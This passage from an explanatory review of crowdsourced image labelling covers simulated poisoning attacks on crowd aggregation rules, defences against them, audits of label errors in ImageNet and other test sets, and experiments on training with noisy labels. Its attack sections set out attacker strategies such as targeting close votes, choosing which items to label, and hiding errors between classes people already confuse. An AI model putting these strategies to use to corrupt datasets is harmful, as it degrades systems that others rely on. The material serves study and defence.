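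Accounts that gave random values moved the results only slightly, and accounts that always gave the highest honest value also did less damage than the optimised accounts. The optimised answers stayed within the range of honest answers to the same item, so a filter for extreme values would not have caught them. The optimised accounts also gave up on targets where they had little chance of success, which kept their weights above those of many honest people. When the program had access to only some of the honest ratings, the optimised accounts did less damage, but in most cases still more than either of the other two kinds.

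Fang and colleagues then tested two defences. The median defence sorts the answers to each item by size, cuts the sorted list into four or five groups, computes a weighted average within each group, and takes the median of those averages. Extreme answers end up in the outer groups, where they have little influence. The removal defence measures how much the results change when each account is left out, and discards the accounts whose absence changes them most.

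Both defences reduced the error. Removal did better, but it requires the platform to know that it is under attack and how many accounts are dishonest. A platform that overestimated the number would remove honest people, starting with those whose answers mattered most. The median defence doesn't require this knowledge, but with 30% dishonest accounts it still left an average squared error of 14.57 on the forecasts, which corresponds to a typical error of nearly four degrees.

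These tests probably overstate how well the defences work, because the program chose its false answers to defeat the undefended rules. An attacker who expected the median would target the middle groups. The median defence also adds little for yes-or-no labels. If 60% of the answers are "yes", the middle group of the sorted list contains only "yes", so the result is the same as an ordinary majority vote.

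### Liars who choose their items

In the experiments so far, the accounts mostly had to label the items they were given. In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the attacking program can choose which items its accounts label. But it has less information than the earlier attackers. It still has access to the honest answers, but it isn't told which rule the platform uses, so it plans its false labels using a stand-in rule.

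The program controlled five accounts that each labelled half of the collection. The table gives the share of correct labels that became false, averaged over eight rules, when the stand-in was Dawid–Skene or a simpler related method. The shares of answers follow from the sizes of the datasets.

| Task | Honest answers per item | Dishonest share of accounts | Dishonest share of answers | Correct labels turned false |
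|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two descriptions match the same product? | 3 | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 10 | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Which of two events came first? | 10 | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Is a tweet about a company positive? | 20 | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |

On the product pairs, the five attacking accounts were fewer than 3% of the labellers but supplied 45% of the answers, because each labelled more than 4,000 pairs while the average honest person labelled 142. If the platform had capped everyone at 142 answers, the five would have supplied 2.8% of the answers, but the cap would also have stopped honest people from labelling more.

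Lies planned against the Dawid–Skene rule worked about as well against most other rules as lies planned specifically against them, so a platform gains little by keeping its rule secret.

#### Control items

Chen and colleagues also checked how two dishonest accounts would score on ten randomly chosen control items. On the tweets and product pairs, the accounts averaged 87% and 91%, better than the honest labellers' 80% and 79%. On the other two tasks, they averaged about 75%, compared with 84% for honest labellers. Even there, a rule strict enough to exclude most of the dishonest accounts would also exclude many honest labellers, because someone who is right 84% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten about one time in five.

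Accounts that followed Miao and colleagues' plan scored well below honest labellers on control items, which have known answers. Dawid–Skene had rated accounts using the same plan highly because it counts a lie as correct once the lie has won the vote. Chen and colleagues' accounts scored better on the control items, presumably because they could fill their quota with easy items and lie about relatively few.

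### Redundancy, assignment and what the attacker can see

The tweets, which had 20 honest answers each, lost the fewest labels in every comparison that included them. This is expected, because a correct majority is harder to overturn when more honest people answer. If honest people are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, two liars who vote together can overturn a correct majority on 38% of items when three honest people answer. When 20 answer, two liars can at most force a tie, on about 0.7% of items, and five could overturn a correct majority on about 3%.

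Chen and colleagues' five accounts did considerably better than that, making 11% of the correct tweet labels wrong while labelling only half of the tweets. One likely reason is that honest mistakes cluster on confusing tweets, which leaves more close votes than independent mistakes would. Rules that weight votes by reliability may also have magnified the effect of the false labels. Either way, a platform that chose its redundancy using the usual formula would overestimate its protection.

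The tweet experiments also show roughly how much attackers gain by choosing which items to label. Miao and colleagues' three accounts, with up to 700 randomly assigned tweets each, supplied at most 9.5% of all answers and changed no more than 2% of the labels. Chen and colleagues' five accounts supplied 11%, chose their own tweets, and did several times as much damage. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different programs and counted the damage differently. But Chen and colleagues also compared the two attacks directly, letting them see and label only 30% of the items, and theirs succeeded 5.7 times as often on average. Random assignment would remove that advantage without reducing accuracy.

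Seeing the honest answers appears to help an attacker more than knowing the rule. When Miao and colleagues hid some of the honest answers from an attacker who controlled 3% of the accounts, the attack did less damage, but it still did more than random lying even when the attacker could see answers for only 30% of the items. An attacker who sees none of the answers cannot tell which votes are close. Miao and colleagues suggest that someone might intercept the answers on their way to the platform, and Fang and colleagues note that contributions to some projects, such as weather reports, are public. Neither is likely for a CAPTCHA or a paid labelling task, where people see only their own answers. Tahmasebian and colleagues conclude that the optimised attack may not be a realistic threat to crowdsourcing.

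A person could still guess which votes will be close by looking at the pictures, since an image that puzzles one labeller often puzzles others. None of these studies simulated such guesses. Lies based on them would presumably do less damage than lies told with full knowledge of the votes, but more than lies told at random.

### Programs in place of people

Real recruits forget instructions, get bored or change their minds, but the simulated liars never do. When Lasecki and colleagues paid people to enter a plainly false word, 28% of those who saw the picture obeyed. At that rate, an attacker who asked five recruits to give false answers to an image would get 1.4 on average, and most of the recruits who refused would give true answers, which would count against the attack. The simulations are therefore better models of one person with a script and several Sybil accounts than of an angry crowd.

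The simulated attackers also answer last. The program reads the finished set of honest answers and adds its own, and the rule then combines them all once. On a working platform, honest answers keep arriving after the false ones, and the platform may stop collecting answers about an image before the attacker reaches it. Many platforms also score labellers as they work, which could help an attacker who answers honestly until their account has gained enough weight and then begins to lie. Tahmasebian and colleagues leave this change of behaviour to future research.

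The four studies provide little evidence about images. The smiles are the only photographs among their recorded datasets, and the studies repeatedly use the same product pairs and tweets. Whether a smile shows enjoyment is also an unusually subtle question. Honest people rarely split five to four over whether a picture shows a cat, so with ordinary objects there would be fewer close votes for the same attack to overturn. Labels that depend on fine distinctions, such as those between similar breeds or species, would be more vulnerable.

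The attackers' false labels cluster on the items where honest people disagree, and the platform can see which items those are. None of the tested defences uses this weakness. The platform could ask more randomly chosen people about the disputed items or have its own staff decide. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work also look for accounts that seek out disputed items. This check would not work on a platform that assigns images at random, but there would be little need for it, because accounts could not choose which images to label.

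## Audits of published image datasets: how many labels are false and why

Published image datasets contain false labels, and several groups of researchers have counted them by looking at the images again. Most of these audits cover test images rather than training images, though ImageNet's makers collected both in much the same way.

### Confident learning

Checking every image by hand is expensive, so auditors often have a model first pick out labels that may be false. One common method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It needs only the images, their stored labels and a model that gives a probability for each class.

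The auditor splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them, and uses it to predict label probabilities for the images in the fourth, then repeats this with each of the other parts held out. These probabilities are called out-of-sample because each comes from a model that never saw that image's label during training. Holding images out matters because a model trained on a dog labelled "fox" might have memorised the wrong answer.

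Each class then gets a threshold. For foxes, it is the average probability of "fox" over all the images labelled "fox". An image counts as a likely fox if its probability of "fox" reaches that threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, it is counted under the most probable one. Separate thresholds allow for a model that usually gives high probabilities to the right label for dogs but lower ones for foxes. In the invented example below, the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. The margin is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label.

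| Image | Given label | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "fox" | Likely class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | 0.88 | 0.10 | dog | −0.78 |
| B | dog | 0.30 | 0.65 | fox | −0.35 |
| C | fox | 0.70 | 0.25 | none | −0.45 |
| D | dog | 0.95 | 0.03 | dog | 0.92 |
| E | fox | 0.35 | 0.33 | none | −0.02 |

A and B are suspects. C is not, because 0.70 is low for a dog, and E doesn't look much like anything.

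The auditor next counts how many images have each combination of given label and likely label. Suppose that of 1,000 images labelled "fox", 700 are likely foxes, 100 are likely dogs, and 200 are left out of the count because they are neither. Scaling the 800 counted images up to 1,000 gives an estimate of 125 dogs among the foxes. Finally, the auditor ranks the suspect images by margin and has people check them, lowest first.

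The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class of the image. This assumption fails if a fox is mislabelled because its photograph is blurred, or because a saboteur chose that particular photograph. The method also finds a false label only when other labels contradict it. If every Norwich terrier in a dataset is labelled a Norfolk terrier, the model learns the same error and the method flags nothing. Even for ordinary mistakes, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors the method flagged in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not match well with those that people recognised.

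### Ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets, including six image datasets. They used the counts to decide how many items to flag and the margins to decide which ones, so image C above would have ranked ahead of image B.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each suspect image alongside clear examples of the given class and of the class the model predicted. They said whether the image showed the given class, the predicted class, both or neither. The label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. For QuickDraw, a collection of some 50 million doodles, the workers checked a random sample of 2,500 suspect images. All the checking cost about $1,600.

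| Dataset | Images | Suspects | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (256 classes) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 10.12% |

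Across all ten datasets, an average of 3.3% of labels were false. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the items that the method had not flagged. To see how much it had missed in ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review about one flagged and one unflagged image from each class. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while the workers had spent five. The experts found something wrong with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since nearly nine in ten images were unflagged, the share of ImageNet images with a problem is closer to 20% than to 6%.

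In about half of that 20%, the given label was true but the image also contained another class. The experts rejected the label outright for about 9% of all the images audited.

### When the player makes the picture

QuickDraw comes from an online game in which players draw a given word. The label is fixed, so a prank produces a false picture rather than a false label, as it would in the ESP Game, where players supply words for a given picture. Either way, a training program receives a mismatched pair. A QuickDraw player who wants cats stored as dogs has to wait for the word "dog", but no second player draws the same picture, so other players can't outvote a bad drawing. The operator can catch it only by having a person or program look at it afterwards. The player also controls every line of the image, unlike someone labelling photographs.

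The 10% figure covers label errors of every kind, not just pranks. The dataset's description says that drawings may be "incomplete or may not match the label". Of the 1,870 confirmed errors, 1,047 looked more like the class the model had suggested, which could easily happen when a player draws badly or misreads the word. The workers agreed that another 240 matched neither word. If the drawings they checked are typical of the 6.8 million suspects, drawings that match neither word make up about 1.3% of the whole collection. An obscene doodle would probably fall in this group, but so would many drawings that players ran out of time to finish. The 1,047 could also include pranks, such as a recognisable cat drawn for every word.

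### How the question produced errors in ImageNet

The people who checked ImageNet's images for its makers found 99.7% of the labels correct. Later auditors estimated that around one in ten labels was false, largely because they asked a different question.

The workers who originally labeled ImageNet were given one class at a time and ticked the images that contained it, without seeing the other 999 classes. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated this task on 10,000 validation images but asked about several plausible labels for each image, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, workers chose another label at least as often as the one in ImageNet. Even when an image showed a single object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten classes for it. Other workers, who saw the candidate labels side by side and had to choose one for each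 object, picked far fewer labels.

ImageNet's workers were asked whether a picture returned by a search engine showed a particular class, such as a Norfolk terrier. A person asked this will probably say yes to any small brown terrier, and ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. The search in effect determined the label, and workers often failed to notice when the result was wrong. Because the question was about one class, the answers also didn't record other objects in the picture. More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several classes, and in almost a third of those, most workers thought that ImageNet's label did not name the main object.

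Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. Six models proposed labels for each image, and the original label was kept if all six models' proposals matched it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five people judged the proposed labels, seeing up to eight together, and the Dawid–Skene method combined their answers. One image labelled "quill" showed a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" showed a school bus. Some disputes could not be settled because ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The original label was right for 90% of the images that kept any label.

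Honest ImageNet workers were already approving pictures that showed a similar class instead of the correct one. A saboteur would have done little further damage, because approving such pictures was also the most effective sabotage available.

### Relabelling by trained people and models

In the most thorough recount, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained a team of seven people to relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The annotators worked through related classes together, wrote down definitions and could see models' suggestions. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. In 8.3% of the images another ImageNet class fitted and the original did not, and in 3.8% no ImageNet class fitted. One image in the first group was labelled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, an almost identical snake. The team identified it by tracing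 the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which a crowd worker paid a few cents would not have done.

The 12% is fairly close to the 9% from the experts' sample, but the share of images found to have several valid labels depends heavily on how hard people look for them. Volkov's team found several valid labels in 33.3% of images, while earlier efforts found them in 11% to 22%.

Datasets built from ImageNet can have a larger share of false labels than ImageNet itself, especially if they collect images that models get wrong. If 10% of labels are false, and a model is marked wrong on all of those images and on a tenth of the rest, label errors account for more than half of its apparent failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% of the images in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. Language-model agents ran its experiments, and AI judges checked the labels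 of images that did not come from ImageNet. The judges missed many errors. On a similar collection, ImageNet-A, their corrected estimate was between 0% and 3%, although a separate analysis by Volkov and colleagues implies at least 5.8%. Newer tests also have faulty labels. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one question in ten in POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, has a wrong or ambiguous label.

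Models now do much of the work that crowds used to do in these audits. They propose labels and select the images that people need to see. *AutoVDC* (2025) tests a system in which one model flags labels that conflict with its own predictions and a second model checks whether those labels are wrong. Volkov and colleagues conclude from their project that a language model alone now labels better than a crowd without training or specialist knowledge, and that trained people working with a model do better than either. In a case study they cite, annotators reviewed difficult images on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and about half the time they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. Later models are presumably better, but people still make the final decision in the most careful relabelling. None of these studies measures how much commercial labelling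 still goes to crowds.

A saboteur would find it harder to join a small trained team than an anonymous crowd, but each team member has more influence. If seven people divide 50,000 images equally, each labels about 7,000. A wrong definition in the team's shared list also affects every image in the class it describes.

### What corrections do to rankings

False labels in a test set matter most if they change which model comes first, because developers use test sets to choose between models. Such labels usually don't change which model comes first. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the ImageNet labels they could and removed the images they could not settle, the ranking of 34 models stayed largely the same.

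The models ranked very differently on just the 1,428 images for which workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet-Large, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The large models had apparently learned more of the recurring mistakes in ImageNet's labels. These images make up only 2.9% of the test set after images without an agreed label are removed, too few to affect the overall result. If they made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the corrected labels began as predictions by a ResNet-50, and that model also rose, from 20th to second.

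Beyer and colleagues found a similar pattern. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, which are ImageNet classes too. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match ImageNet's choice about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time. They had learned which object the dataset's makers were likely to have searched for. Gains in accuracy on ImageNet's original labels have also become a weaker sign of gains on the new labels. Each extra percentage point on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

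Volkov and colleagues' corrections reverse the order of some leading models. On the original labels, SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text, scores 85.8%, while EfficientNetV2, which was trained on class labels, scores 87.1%. On the corrected labels, SigLIP2 scores 88.4% and EfficientNetV2 scores 88.2%. Part of the change comes from accepting any of several valid labels.

### Looking for sabotage

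A false label does not show why someone gave it. The sidewinder error could have been a deliberate joke by someone who knew snakes, and the stored label would be the same. An audit can therefore put an upper limit on the number of sabotaged labels, but it can't count them.

The number of false labels in a dataset is an upper limit on the number of deliberate ones, but most of the figures from confident learning are minimums, so they don't provide that limit. To find it, people must check every image, as Volkov's team did, or a random sample of the images that the model did not flag. On that basis, at most about 12% of ImageNet's validation labels could be sabotage, and similar classes and a badly chosen question adequately explain most of those. Nobody has done such a recount of the training set, which is what an attacker would want to corrupt. Beyer and colleagues checked it with a strong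 model whose predictions differed from roughly 10% of the labels, but some of those differences must be the model's mistakes.

A dataset with a low overall error rate can also have many false labels in one class. ImageNet's training set has 1,000 classes of about 1,280 images each, so an attacker who corrupted half of one class would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate of the whole set.

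An investigator would have to look at how the errors are distributed to tell sabotage from carelessness. Detecting each pattern of errors requires a particular record, and each pattern can have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Record needed | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller is wrong far more often than others on the same images | Who gave each answer | Misunderstood the definition |
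| Several labellers give the same false answers | Every answer before voting, and who gave it | Confusing images, or all asked the same AI model |
| Errors bunch together within hours or days | When each answer arrived | New instructions, or a batch of hard images |
| Errors run from one class to another | Stored labels and reliable corrections | The two classes look alike or overlap |

A high error count can clearly distinguish a labeller who lies from an honest one. An honest labeller who mislabels 5% of 500 images makes about 25 errors. One who also lies about 5% of the images makes about 49, and fewer than one honest labeller in 10,000 would make that many by chance. But to count the errors, the investigator needs the correct label for all 500 images.

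Only the last pattern can be found in a dataset that stores just labels, because confident learning counts errors by pairs of classes. But honest errors are also concentrated in particular pairs. *Confident Learning* reports an estimated 645 missiles in ImageNet labeled "projectile", and these errors are unlikely to be deliberate. Several hundred leopards labeled "bathtub" would be much more suspicious, so a careful attacker would choose two classes that people already confuse.

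Detecting the other three patterns requires records that datasets often lack. Confident learning is designed for datasets that don't record who gave which label, which its inventors treat as the general case. The ImageNet audits by Northcutt, Beyer, Tsipras, Volkov and their colleagues all collected new answers instead of analysing the original workers' votes. Beyer and colleagues published their raters' answers, but those cover only the relabelling, not the original labels used to train a decade of models.

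More detailed records exist. The bird photographs that Song and colleagues searched for collusion came with each person's answers, but there were only 108 photographs. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) brings together eight public datasets that record which anonymous annotator labelled each example, but all eight contain text rather than images. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges developers to publish individual answers, mainly so that majority votes don't erase minority views. Some projects deliberately make it impossible, even for themselves, to link a response to the person who gave it, as a sample dataset description in *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) explains.

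Privacy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because an investigator needs to know which answers came from the same person but not who that person is. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that publishing medical annotations under random identifiers usually carries little risk if details such as timestamps are made less precise. Less precise timestamps would still show a week-long campaign but might hide an hour-long one. Random identifiers also wouldn't expose Sybil accounts. Only the platform could search for those, because the internet addresses that might connect them are too sensitive to publish.

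## Training experiments with random and careless label errors

Perhaps one in ten of ImageNet's labels is wrong, yet developers have trained good models on it for more than a decade. To find out how much wrong labels matter, researchers deliberately change some of a dataset's labels to wrong ones, train a model on the dataset, and test it on images whose labels they didn't change. Random errors do surprisingly little harm in these experiments, but the mistakes people actually make do more harm.

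### How the right rule survives

Suppose a researcher has photographs in ten classes and replaces 40% of the labels, choosing evenly among the nine wrong classes. Of the cat photographs, 60% are still labelled "cat", and about 4.4% carry each of the wrong labels. A model that cannot distinguish one cat photograph from another gets the lowest average training penalty by matching its probabilities to these frequencies, so it settles near 0.6 for "cat" and 0.044 for each other class. It is less confident than it would be with perfect labels, but it still rates "cat" far above any other class.

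If all the mislabeled cats are labeled "dog" instead, 60% of the cats are labeled "cat" and 40% "dog", and the margin falls from about 56 percentage points to 20. The margin is 10 points with 45% false labels and zero with 50%. Above 50%, the model learns to label cats as dogs.

| Labels replaced | Correct class keeps | Each wrong class, if errors spread evenly | One wrong class, if it gets all the errors |
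|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |

With ten classes and evenly spread errors, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image until the error rate reaches 90%, when all ten labels are equally common. With *K* classes, the limit is (*K* − 1)/*K*. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that below this limit, certain neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows indefinitely.

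A real training set is finite, and label errors cancel out only where there are enough similar images. If 40% of the labels in a two-class set are wrong, the majority label is wrong 32% of the time in a group of five similar images and about 2% of the time in a group of 101.

### Formal classes of label noise

Theorists classify label noise by what the chance of an error may depend on. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) reviews the main classes for problems with two labels. The last column of the table gives a rough counterpart for each class among labellers.

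| Class | How labels become false | Rough counterpart in a crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Random (or symmetric) noise | Every label has the same chance of flipping | People who click at random |
| Class-conditional (or asymmetric) noise | The chance depends on the true class | People who often call trucks cars |
| Massart noise | The chance varies from image to image but stays below a fixed limit under one half | Honest people, if no image misleads most of them |
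| Tsybakov noise | The chance may come close to one half, but only for a small share of images | The same, with a few very hard images |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance picks the labels that an adversary may change, and the adversary decides whether to change them | Liars whom the platform assigns to images at random |
| Poisoning | The adversary picks the images, up to a fixed number | Liars who choose their images |

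For random noise, a short formula explains why learning still works. A model disagrees with a stored label when the model is wrong and the label is right, or the reverse. If each label flips with probability η and the model's true error rate is *R*, it disagrees with a fraction

η + (1 − 2η)*R*

of the labels. With η at 20%, a model that is truly wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better model still comes out ahead, so a developer can even choose between models using test labels that contain random errors.

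But the gap between the two has shrunk from five points to three, and a smaller gap takes more data to detect. In the theorem that Diochnos presents, the number of examples guaranteed to be enough grows as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the noise rate. Compared with noise-free labels, that is 2.8 times as many examples at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Learning under malicious classification noise takes no more examples than learning under random noise at the same rate. The adversary's only extra option is to leave some labels correct, and a correct label never helps a bad rule more than the true one. An adversary who can choose which images to mislabel can do more damage. In one of the review's examples, the developer wants a model that errs on fewer than, say, 5% of inputs. The adversary finds a group that makes up slightly over 5% of the data and flips just over half of its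 labels, or little more than 2.5% of all labels. Every rule that best fits the data is then wrong on the whole group.

These results concern a program that searches a set of candidate rules for the one with the fewest disagreements, and all except the formula assume that the set contains a perfect rule. They indicate what is possible but cannot be used to predict how a particular neural network will behave.

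### Memorisation

Neural networks can also memorise wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones. A network with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers learned to reproduce them all, but on new images it was right 9.78% of the time, no better than guessing. A larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet's training set, and training took only moderately longer than with true labels. When only some of CIFAR-10's labels were randomised, the networks still reproduced every false one, and their errors on new images rose steadily with the share of false labels.

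Memorising a false label causes errors when a new image resembles the mislabelled one. A program that copied the label of the most similar training image would be wrong about 40% of the time if 40% of the labels were false. Networks do much better because they learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) showed this order of learning by randomising between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST's handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had matched most of the training labels, then declined as the network fitted the false ones. True labels on cats all push the network in a similar direction, but the network has to fit each randomly mislabelled cat separately.

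A developer can therefore limit the damage by stopping training early, when accuracy on held-out images is highest. The held-out labels don't have to be perfect, because random errors preserve the ranking of models. Another option is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. Arpit and colleagues compared standard techniques and found dropout the best at slowing memorisation without reducing what the network learned from true labels.

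On MNIST, Arpit and colleagues found that noisy data required a larger network for the best accuracy, even though larger networks have more room to memorise. They suggest that a larger network can store the exceptions without disturbing the general rule. They saw no such relationship for random labels on CIFAR-10.

The most quoted demonstration of robustness is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept all the correct labels in a dataset and added randomly labelled examples.

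| Dataset | Random labels added per correct label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct class among the top five guesses) |

The result in the first row makes sense because the correct digit is still the most common label. Of the 101 labels, one is correct by design and about ten more are correct by chance, while each wrong digit gets about ten, so the correct digit leads by about one. As expected, when the researchers made one wrong digit more common than the others, accuracy hardly changed until that digit was nearly as frequent as the correct one.

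On a platform that stores one label per image, a crowd's false labels replace correct ones rather than adding to them. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than adding false ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. They reused the same images with contradictory labels, which no network could memorise, but a smaller test with fresh images gave almost the same result. They also assumed that nobody was choosing the errors deliberately.

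They also added pictures that belonged to none of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and gave them random labels. These did about half as much damage as mislabelled pictures from the dataset itself. A prankster who submits something unrelated may therefore do less harm than one who mixes up two real classes.

Later work has made memorisation look less harmful in itself. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) summarises studies which found that memorisation need not reduce accuracy on new images, and that high accuracy may even require some memorisation. Researchers still disagree about which parts of a network memorise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training first on wholly random labels can help or hurt later training on true ones. There is also no settled explanation of why networks that can memorise anything learn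 good rules from real data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the random-label result as a puzzle for the classical theory of learning.

### What human errors do

All these experiments used computer-generated errors, whereas *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) used errors made by people. The researchers paid 747 Mechanical Turk workers three cents per ten images to relabel CIFAR-10's training images, with three workers labelling each image. They used no control items and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern.

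Individual answers were wrong about 18% of the time, which is high for such simple classes, but the images are only 32 pixels wide. Majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.0%. If the workers had made mistakes independently, the rate would have been at most 8.3%, so they tended to get the same images wrong. The researchers also built a deliberately bad version of the labels, using a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one, which made 40.2% of the labels wrong. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each image, and 40.2% of the answers were wrong.

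For comparison, Wei and colleagues made artificial versions with the same confusion rates between classes. If workers had labelled 10% of trucks "automobile", a computer gave that label to 10% of trucks chosen at random. The researchers then trained the same kind of network on each version without any special precautions.

| Labels | False labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
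|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | almost none | 92.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer kept | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original | almost none | 76.7% | – |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

On CIFAR-10, human errors in 9% of the labels did nearly as much damage as artificial errors in 40%.

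People mostly confuse similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles or deer and horses, which narrows the margin between those classes. The artificial errors confuse the same classes equally often, so the gap between the last two columns must come from which images are mislabeled. Suppose 20% of trucks are labeled "automobile". If a computer chose them at random, about 80% of each kind of truck is still labeled "truck", and the model learns the right rule. If the false labels instead fall on almost every small pickup and few other trucks, the model learns that small pickups are automobiles. The margin for trucks as a whole is the same in both cases, but in the second it is reversed for small pickups.

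Wei and colleagues confirmed that the workers' errors cluster in this way. They sorted the images of each class into five groups by appearance, and the error rates differed between groups far more than chance would explain. They also found that networks memorise human errors more readily than artificial ones, presumably because an ambiguous picture with a false label resembles pictures that carry that label correctly.

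The gap shrank to only 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. The same test found clustering in only about half of the 100 classes, which may partly explain the smaller gap. Pine trees, shrews and streetcars had a worse problem, because the workers' most common answer was a wrong class, and more data from the same workers would not correct that.

### Two remedies and where they fail

Loss correction changes the penalty to allow for known confusions. The developer first estimates a transition matrix, which is like a Dawid–Skene confusion matrix but covers the whole crowd instead of one labeller. Suppose workers label 30% of trucks "automobile" and never make the reverse mistake. If a model is 99% sure an image shows a truck but the stored label is "automobile", the penalty would normally be 4.6. Loss correction multiplies the model's probabilities by the matrix, which gives a 31% chance of finding that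 label, so the penalty is only 1.2 and the false label changes the model much less.

The usual version of this method applies one error rate to all trucks, so it cannot correct for small pickups that workers almost always mislabel. The developer must also estimate the matrix, which is difficult without some images whose true class is known. When 40.2% of CIFAR-10's labels were artificially corrupted with a single error rate per class, exactly as the method assumes, the correction raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Ordinary training probably already ranked the correct class first in most cases, so a better estimate of the odds could add little.

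The other approach trains mainly on images with a low penalty, because networks learn most correctly labelled images early in training, when randomly mislabelled ones still have a high penalty. In a method called co-teaching, two networks train side by side and each selects images for the other. DivideMix, a related but more elaborate method, also uses the images it identifies as probably mislabelled.

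| Training method | CIFAR-10, one worker | CIFAR-10, any wrong answer kept | CIFAR-100, one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Loss correction | 86.9% | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| Co-teaching | 90.3% | 83.8% | 60.4% |
| DivideMix | 95.2% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

DivideMix's lead comes partly from better training in general, since it reaches 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10's original labels, where ordinary training reaches 92.9%. But the worst human labels lower its accuracy by less than three points, compared with about fifteen for ordinary training.

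Selecting by penalty can go wrong in two ways. Unusual but correctly labelled images also have a high penalty, so the program may discard photos of a rare dog breed along with the mistakes. It may also keep false labels that follow a pattern, because these soon have a low penalty. If almost every small pickup is labelled "automobile", the network learns this as easily as a true rule, and the few correctly labelled pickups get the high penalty instead. The method therefore works best against scattered errors, which do the least harm.

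### Starting from a pretrained model

The networks in most of these experiments started from random numbers and learned everything from the labels. Many developers now start from a model that has already learned from many other images. Some of this earlier training is self-supervised, meaning that it uses no labels, so a labelling crowd has no influence on it. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) uses self-supervised training on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, Wei and colleagues' relabelled sets. The network first learns from the images alone, then trains in the ordinary way on the workers' labels. The developer doesn't need clean labels or an estimate of the error rate.

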